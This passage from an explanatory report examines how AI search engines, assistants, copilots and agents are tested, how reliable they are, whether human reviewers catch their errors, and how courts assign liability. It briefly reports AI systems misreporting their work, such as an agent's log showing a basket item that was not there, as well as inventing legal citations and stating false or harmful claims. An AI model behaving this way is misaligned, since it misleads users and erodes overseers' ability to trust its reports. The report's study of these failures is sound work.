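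Most of these audits test answer engines, but they measure quite different things. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, 21 people with technical expertise compared an answer engine with Google. Seven used Perplexity, seven used Bing Copilot and seven used YouChat. They asked questions from their own fields, where they could spot mistakes, and questions about public debates.

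The researchers grouped the complaints into 16 failings. All 21 participants complained about citations that did not support the text and answers that were too thin. These figures count people who raised a concern, so they don't show how often the products were wrong. One participant thought a statement was true but couldn't find it in the cited source, which illustrates why accuracy and citation support need separate tests.

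The study also found that people clicked on about four sources per question with Google but only about one with an answer engine. Some of that gap is inevitable, because with Google a person usually has to open a page to get an answer. More worryingly, answer-engine users checked less when a question agreed with their own opinion, clicking on 0.5 sources on average, compared with 1.7 when it went against their opinion.

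*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, turned the complaints into measurements and applied them to answer engines and "deep research" products, which search for longer and write reports. It made roughly 80,000 checks of whether a source supported a statement. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Perplexity's deep research product had the highest share of unsupported statements, at 97.5%. A language model made these judgements and agreed only moderately with human checkers (a correlation of 0.62), so the exact figures deserve some caution. The products have also changed since 2025.

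In the most detailed recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected its AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above the links. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. After correcting for mistakes by their checking software, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

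The researchers also graded the overviews for medical quality, using OpenAI's HealthBench. Doctors wrote its grading criteria, some of which deduct points. For example, an answer loses eight points for advising someone to take a double dose of warfarin after missing one. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. For some questions, the doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one.

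HealthBench is a test for assistants, but Google presents its overviews as part of search. Some of the questions were whole conversations, which few people would paste into a search box. Google could fairly object that a summary above a list of links doesn't need to cover everything a doctor would say, so the completeness score is probably too harsh. The objection doesn't apply to harmful claims, which are as dangerous in a summary as in a conversation.

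An overview's medical accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. A company that reported only citation support could therefore improve its score without giving patients better medical information. Also, 17.6% of overviews answering high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% of those answering low-risk questions. A test of citation accuracy would leave these overviews out because they have no citations to check.

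News audits vary even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90%. Readers could form very different impressions of the same answers depending on which figure a headline used.

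Tests of whether chatbots repeat false claims are even harder to compare. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its news tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported an experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories from foreign states. The tests covered different claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved.

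The NPR experiment is more useful for comparing frames. Chatbots exposed users to fewer falsehoods than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did worse than the search results. So a company can't assume that its chatbot's good results also apply to its search summaries, even if closely related models write both.

### The election test and the developer interface

Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two AI features of Google Search, on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

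In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. Claude was wrong or outdated on a third of these questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, compared with Forum AI's 36% for elections. The two projects used different questions and products, and probably defined errors differently.

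According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected to the result for Claude because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build the model into their own software. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

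Anthropic's general point is right. The chatbot a voter opens in a browser is a model plus hidden instructions, search tools and filters, and some of these may be missing from the developer version. In 2024, a group that had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the web versions could give different answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit and colleagues wrote scripts to operate the actual websites because the developer interfaces didn't supply all the citations and sources they needed.

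But this point defends Claude only if the missing safeguards would have changed the answers, and the nonprofit's comparison suggests that they would not have changed them much. Anthropic also sells the developer interface as a product, so a news site that builds a voting guide on it may give its readers the version without the safeguards. And if a company dismisses poor results from a developer interface as weak evidence about its consumer chatbot, it can't reasonably use good results from one in its advertising.

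The nonprofit took its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so it tested assistants on the kind of short query that people type into a search engine. That is realistic if voters use chatbots this way, but the assistants might have done better or worse in a longer conversation.

Error rates also leave out unanswered questions. The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A company could cut its error rate by making its chatbot refuse more often. A refusal with a link to the election office would be acceptable from a search engine, but a Spanish-speaking voter who expected help from an assistant would have reason to complain.

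### Two agents that both average 90%

You can't tell from even an accurate error rate whether a system would get the same question right tomorrow. Suppose a pharmacy tests two agents like the pair Rabanser and colleagues describe, except that each gets 90% of its orders right. One always fails on the same tenth of orders, while the other has a 90% chance of getting any given order right.

To tell the steady agent from the erratic one, the pharmacy has to repeat each task. Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system completes successfully in all k attempts. With five attempts, the steady agent still scores 0.90, but the erratic agent scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Many developers instead report pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts and would give the erratic agent an almost perfect score.

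Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on a single task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average across tasks.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Succeeds in all five attempts (pass^5) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
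| Succeeds at least once in five (pass@5) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A test with five runs per task would slightly overstate the erratic agent's consistency, at about 0.71 on average, because the agent would succeed on all five runs of many tasks by luck. Outcome consistency also needs to be read alongside the success rate, since an agent that failed every task every time would score a perfect 1.

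The steady agent is better suited to agent work, as long as the pharmacy can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person. If the pharmacy can't, a patient whose drug falls into the tenth that the agent gets wrong would receive the wrong order every month, and running the agent again wouldn't help.

The erratic agent would make a reasonable copilot for a pharmacist who can recognise a bad draft and ask for another, because the next attempt will usually be right. Engineers might also be able to turn it into a decent agent. If its errors are independent and the task is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to renew a prescription, the software could run it five times and follow the majority, which would be right about 99% of the time. This would improve reliability by changing the system instead of its description. The gain would be smaller if the attempts tended to fail together,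 as they might if they all relied on the same bad web page.

Neither agent would be a good assistant for patients, because a patient typically asks once, can't recognise a bad answer, and has a one in ten chance of getting one from either agent.

Real models fall between these extremes. *EarthRecord* (2026) ran a dozen models three times each on 226 questions about satellite images. Three of them had almost the same average success, but they differed in how often they were right every time:

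| Model | Average success | Right in all three runs | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 72.6% | 36 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 49 |

A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer one over another. If DeepSeek Flash had been as erratic as the second pharmacy agent, with the same chance of success on every question, it would have been right in all three runs on only about 53% of questions. So most of its failures were repeatable, though far from all.

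### Four dimensions of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose for agents. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured reliability separately from performance, and they group the measures into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** has four measures: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money.
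- **Robustness** has three: how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, when data arrives in a different format, and when the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** also has three. Two cover whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and whether it is more confident when it is right. The other, the Brier score, combines both.
- **Safety** has two: how often the agent stays within set limits, and how serious the violations are when it doesn't.

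Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent handles refunds and booking changes. They used 26 of the 50 tasks in its airline section because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also reworded the instructions five ways and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

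Reliability improved less than accuracy overall, and most of its small gain came from τ-bench. Reliability hardly improved on GAIA, possibly because open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

The dimensions also improved unevenly. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. But they remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled failed tools well, but many did worse when the user rephrased a request. That would matter a lot for questions about medicines, because patients word the same question about warfarin differently.

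The study has some limits. Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what people use agents for, and on τ-bench a single task makes up nearly 4% of the total. The researchers ran each model inside their own simple software, not the commercial products built around that model, and used a language model to judge safety violations. The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and a different weighting could change the rankings. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because good behaviour 99% of the time could otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

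They argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to normal use. Utah could apply this to Doctronic by requiring the system to make the same recommendation on repeated, identical requests before physicians stop reviewing every renewal.

Such a rule would also require far more testing than most companies report. If a system makes no serious mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent places fewer than one dangerous order in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a dangerous order. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 tasks come to only 130 trials, and repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent. Even if an agent passed all 130, its true failure rate could be 2%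 or more. That might be good enough for a copilot with an attentive reviewer, but not for an agent that orders blood thinners by itself.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested whether the gap between capability and reliability disappears on easy tasks. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

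The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions about images, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

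These figures exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions. When writing the original questions, the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. This focus on known weak spots makes the test useful for finding problems, but not for estimating how often an ordinary user will meet one. The test also excludes tools, because the researchers wanted to measure the model alone. A product that can zoom in on a picture or run a calculation might do better, while an agent that has to get 20 such steps right in a row might do much worse.

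Still, the drop matters when choosing a frame. Someone who asks an assistant one easy question will probably get the right answer, but a company that automates the same task and runs it thousands of times will see failures, and it can't assume they will occur only in hard cases.

### Who should choose the test

Some tests only make sense for some frames. nDCG measures how well a list is ranked, so it doesn't apply to an agent that produces no list of pages. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score highly on consistency but be nearly useless. For such a tool, pass@k is a better measure because it checks whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the user needs only one good idea. Running the same set of tests on every product would be expensive, and the results would often be irrelevant.

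A company can use the way it frames a product to choose an easy test. It could call the product an assistant and publish preference ratings, or call it a copilot and publish how much time it saves, without ever measuring how often the product's advice on medicines is wrong. Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot allows this because it defines performance partly by what users expect.

Google's AI overviews show how a product can stop being held to its old standard without clearly being held to a new one. Google has strict criteria for ranking health pages and favours sources such as universities and governments. But Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five search results, and that the pages they did cite scored lower than those results on four of six measures of credibility. The ranking and its nDCG could therefore remain excellent while people read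 the overview at the top of the page instead. Agnoli and colleagues recommend holding the overviews at least to Google's own standards for ranking health information, which seems reasonable because the overviews appear in its search results.

Companies don't always choose flattering tests. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google's researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* partly from questions its models had got wrong, and that a rival's model came first with 92.4%. OpenAI published HealthBench, which outsiders could then use to examine Google. Public tests are harder to confine to one product framing, because anyone can apply them to a competitor's product or to the same model under another name.

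A sensible compromise is to let the frame add tests but not remove those that a product's actual use requires. An answer engine would then have to rank sources well, report them accurately and give correct answers, because its users depend on all three. Testers could credit a copilot for its reviewer only if they counted the errors that reviewers let through, and the copilot would lose that credit once the reviewer stopped checking every case. Testers would use the version customers get and repeat questions that the product will face repeatedly. If a recipe chatbot declines medical questions, testers would only have to check that it declines them every time.

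## Whether a supervising person makes up for a copilot's errors

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. This assumes that a person who approves each step will catch a good share of the mistakes. Companies rely heavily on that assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. Whether this supervision makes a copilot safe depends on how many errors those people catch.

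### The remaining-error formula

The errors that reach a patient are the ones that the system makes and the reviewer misses:

remaining error = system's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose a copilot gets 10% of its draft replies wrong and a pharmacist catches 90% of the bad drafts. Then 1% of the replies that go out are wrong. If a better copilot gets only 2% of its drafts wrong but the pharmacist catches only half of those, 1% of the replies that go out are still wrong. If the improvement made the pharmacist less careful, the company would have cut the copilot's errors by four fifths without making patients safer.

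The formula leaves out mistakes the reviewer introduces. If the pharmacist also turns one in 100 good drafts into a bad one, the better copilot's remaining error rate roughly doubles, to about 2%.

A reviewer's usual accuracy may not hold when they check a copilot's draft. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 70% would together miss only 6%. As the paper acknowledges, this works if the two tend to miss different hazards. But a pharmacist who reads the copilot's draft before thinking about the question is hardly an independent check on it.

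### Why vigilance may fall as errors become rare

People looking for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, as do drivers watching for hazards, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

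Misses still fell in Wolfe's experiment, from 3.5% of searches to 0.3%, but they would have fallen to 0.07% if people had stayed as alert as before. A more accurate system will therefore usually leave fewer errors, though perhaps several times as many as its maker would predict from an early trial. The size of the effect may differ for a copilot, because checking a written reply for a missing warning is a different task from searching an image.

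Rare errors make checking boring, and they also give the reviewer less reason to check carefully. If checking a draft takes two minutes, a pharmacist whose copilot errs 10% of the time finds a bad draft about every 20 minutes, but at an error rate of 0.1%, finding one takes about 33 hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as errors become rare. The model covers only financial incentives, and a pharmacist presumably also cares about patients' safety. Still, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment, recruiters given better AI recommendations put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than recruiters given worse recommendations.

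Not every experiment finds such a large effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true with the help of AI predictions. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to their judgement. The larger problem was that they trusted their own opinions too much and overrode confident predictions that were usually right. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, adding people would barely improve on full automation. The participants were members of the public checking facts online, so the result may not carry over to pharmacists, but it does show that an approval step can take time and add almost no accuracy.

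Time is the other limit on review. Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes to write a reply, three minutes to check a draft properly and 30 seconds to skim one. Proper checking saves at most two minutes, and less when the draft needs rewriting, while skimming saves four and a half. An employer who measures replies per hour will therefore reward skimming. Greater volume can also outweigh greater accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

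### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have already run into this limit. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

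The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
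| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently worked as hard as before, but they had a fixed amount of attention and approved the extra code with little of it.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is evidence in favour of the new arrangement, and AI reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes that people no longer looked for. But developers usually undo a change because it has caused visible trouble, and a security hole may cause none for years. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also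 couldn't tell how closely people read the changes they approved without comment, so the study doesn't provide either of the numbers needed for the formula.

Public projects show a similar shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories. Of those that got any review, 59% had only other agents as recorded reviewers. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a record.

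The best evidence on the share of errors that reviewers miss is a laboratory experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a mistake that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The instructions explained that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

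Participants resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. With reviewers like these, a system that was wrong 10% of the time would leave about 6% of its work wrong. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five after most of their misses, so asking them whether they were sure would not have identified the bad approvals. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

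Careful work took longer, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Alertness also faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the exact rate is unreliable.

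These reviewers had no stake in the code, and professionals who must maintain it might do better. But two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong. A reviewer at work would see far fewer mistakes and might be less alert.

Casual review is poorly suited to catching security flaws, because insecure code usually runs normally. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and a scan of public files that found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of the AI-written Python files. The two studies used different code, so the lower rate in public files doesn't show that reviewers removed flaws. An older experiment, described in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely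 to believe their code was secure. Today's models are much better than the one in that experiment, but the participants' misplaced confidence closely resembles what Dissanayake and colleagues found.

### Doctors and lawyers with wrong advice in front of them

An expert should be a better reviewer than a member of the public, and often is, but experts still miss errors. In the trial of 44 AI-trained doctors reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with unaltered ChatGPT advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. The figure was 76.1% when the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, doctors got roughly 60% of them right. On that estimate, their review failed about 40% of the time, which is too often for a pharmacy to rely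 on it as a safeguard.

Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
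|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the rarity of errors can't explain these results. People can fail to catch errors simply because they saw a plausible answer first.

A copilot that makes errors can still be worth having if the expert makes more mistakes alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system suggested diagnoses during a randomly selected portion of these consultations. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI.

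When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who didn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the same symptoms had misled them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish how much harm the suggestions did. But the 38.8% is evidence against any calculation that treats the doctor's errors and the model's as independent. The cases were deliberately hard, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

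The people a copilot helps most may also be the least able to catch its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. A company that uses a copilot to replace senior staff with junior staff could therefore catch a smaller share of the copilot's errors.

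Doctors at work may be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't, and could hardly tell the two sets apart. This suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

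For lawyers, the evidence comes mainly from court cases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, and that a public database has logged more than 2,293 incidents of lawyers citing invented cases. Nobody knows how many other lawyers caught an invented case before filing, so the count doesn't give a miss rate. But it does show that some lawyers don't check their citations, even though anyone with a legal database can look one up in a minute.

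The product frame is part of the explanation. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known that AI could invent things, or had thought it was equivalent to a legal database such as Westlaw. They were using a drafting tool as if it were a search engine, and saw no reason to check whether its sources existed.

### Searchers who leave the links unopened

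In AI search, the user is the only reviewer and can check the answer by following the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

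If opening a page always revealed any error in the summary, and people had no other way to notice one, around 91% of errors would go unnoticed, because people click in only about 9% of visits. The true figure is probably lower, since people also catch errors from what they already know or by running a second search. Many summaries are also harmless to take on trust, such as one that gives a film's running time.

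Pew Research Center didn't assign summaries at random, and Google showed them more often for long searches and questions, so other differences between the searches may explain part of the gap. But the 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison. Hardly anyone used the citations to check the answer, so a company can't count them as a safeguard just because it provides them.

### Where checking works

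Review works much better when errors are visible. In the coding experiment, participants readily identified faulty code when an automatic check failed and a comment explained the problem. Software teams can write many such tests, and a pharmacy can do something similar by running every draft through a conventional drug-interaction database. If a copilot is wrong 10% of the time, automatic tests catch 80% of the errors and the pharmacist catches half of the rest, the remaining error is 1%. The pharmacist then needs only half the catch rate that the formula's first example required, provided the tests run on every draft. The errors that the tests miss will often be subtle, though, so a company shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch as large a share of them as before.

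Some tasks are also easy to check. A person can quickly see whether a copilot has put a meeting on the right day, but checking a diagnosis may take as long as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Reviewers are therefore likely to check work such as diagnoses least carefully, even though it needs the most scrutiny.

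Better interfaces have produced mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent that browses the web for them. One participant was using it to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket, but there were only two. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Faster checking makes proper review more practical, but the added confidence is worrying.

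Letting people take part earlier can help as well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who could edit the plan and step in during the work fixed some of the agent's errors. They also made some good plans worse, and trusted bad results because the plans seemed plausible.

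The most promising approach is to send reviewers only the cases where the system signals that it might be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system signaled its likely errors better. Selective review also eases the problem of rare errors, since reviewers find mistakes more often when they see only doubtful cases. It fails when the system is wrong but reports high confidence, because those cases never reach a person.

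### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone shields the technology and its maker from blame.

A copilot can easily leave its reviewer responsible for errors they had no time to catch. If a proper check takes three minutes and an employer expects 60 approvals an hour, a pharmacist can't properly check most of the drafts. When one of them harms a patient, the record will include a licensed professional's approval. The company can then describe the case as human error and leave the system and the workload unchanged.

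Defenders of the copilot frame reply that professionals already answer for the tools they use. An accountant can't blame a spreadsheet for a mistake, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that such fabrications are a foreseeable engineering risk, which supports holding lawyers to a stricter standard of technological competence.

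The reply is convincing for invented citations. The lawyer could have looked up the case, had the authority to remove it and chose when to file. It is much less convincing for the pharmacist who lacks the time to check 60 drafts an hour, or for a junior radiologist who has no reference answer to consult. Professionals also need to know how a tool tends to fail before they can fairly be held responsible for using it. *From Process to Evidence* argues that legal aid clinics and trial judges should not have to measure AI reliability themselves, and that the legal system needs a body of evidence and experts who can apply it.

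Blame is a poor substitute for catching errors. Fear of losing a licence may make a pharmacist more careful, but it doesn't give them more time. The EU's liability directive protects the patient's compensation in such a case, but not the pharmacist's licence.

### When "copilot" describes a working safeguard

The name is accurate in a weak sense whenever a person has to press a button. For the person's presence to justify a lower standard for the machine, the product and the workplace around it should meet stricter conditions:

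- Nothing takes effect until the reviewer approves it, and rejecting a draft is as easy as accepting it.
- The reviewer can compare the draft with something other than the copilot's own account, such as the patient's record or a drug reference. The FDA's clinician-review condition for medical software asks for something similar.
- The reviewer knows enough to recognise a mistake, and the workload leaves time to look for one.
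- The company has measured how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work, and repeats the measurement when the model or the workload changes.
- The remaining error is acceptable for the task and no worse than what the same person would produce without the copilot.

Few companies publish anything about the fourth condition, but it isn't especially hard to meet. A pharmacy could plant known errors in the pharmacist's queue and stop any that are approved from reaching a patient. If pharmacists caught 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. If the copilot is wrong 10% of the time and the planted errors resemble the real ones, the error rate after review would be between about 0.6% and 1.7%. Psychologists are studying a related technique, probe trials, as a way to keep people alert when real targets are rare.

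The last phase of Utah's prescription pilot fails the first condition, because physicians will review only a random sample of renewals. If they reviewed 10% of renewals in time to stop a mistake, and caught 90% of the errors in that sample, they would stop only 9% of all errors. The state could use a sample that size to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but the system would need the reliability expected of an agent.

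## Whether courts and regulators follow the label on AI search and chatbots

When a copilot makes a mistake, its maker can blame the person who approved the draft. The operator of a search engine can blame the websites it lists, and courts have largely accepted that argument for years. If a web page falsely accuses a shop of fraud, the page's author made the accusation and the search engine only helped people find it. This argument is weaker for answer engines because they write the text themselves.

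### Why "search engine" has been a favourable label

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act only when someone points out a specific violation that is obvious at first sight. The court reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that no operator could check every page before listing it. Operators also usually have no contact with the people who write the pages, so they can't easily find out whether the content is true. The court had been slightly stricter about autocomplete in 2013. It held that Google is responsible in principle for the suggestions because its own software produces them, but normally only once it knows about a violation.

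The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, similarly protects companies that store other people's content until they learn that it is illegal. American law gives more protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even after a complaint. The service loses that protection if it helped create the information.

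All of these rules depend on the content being someone else's. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that once people understand an AI output as the provider's own statement, German courts no longer treat the provider as a neutral intermediary, and in principle it is as liable as if it had written the text.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. It advised readers to get a lawyer if they received a demand for payment. A second search six days later produced a new accusation, about surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages.

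Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary named in the first overview emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview has since changed and now includes a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

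On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted most of what the publishers requested. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), prohibits Google from repeating eight accusations about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is an interim injunction, a fast order issued before any full trial. The court did not have to find that Google had been careless, and it awarded no damages.

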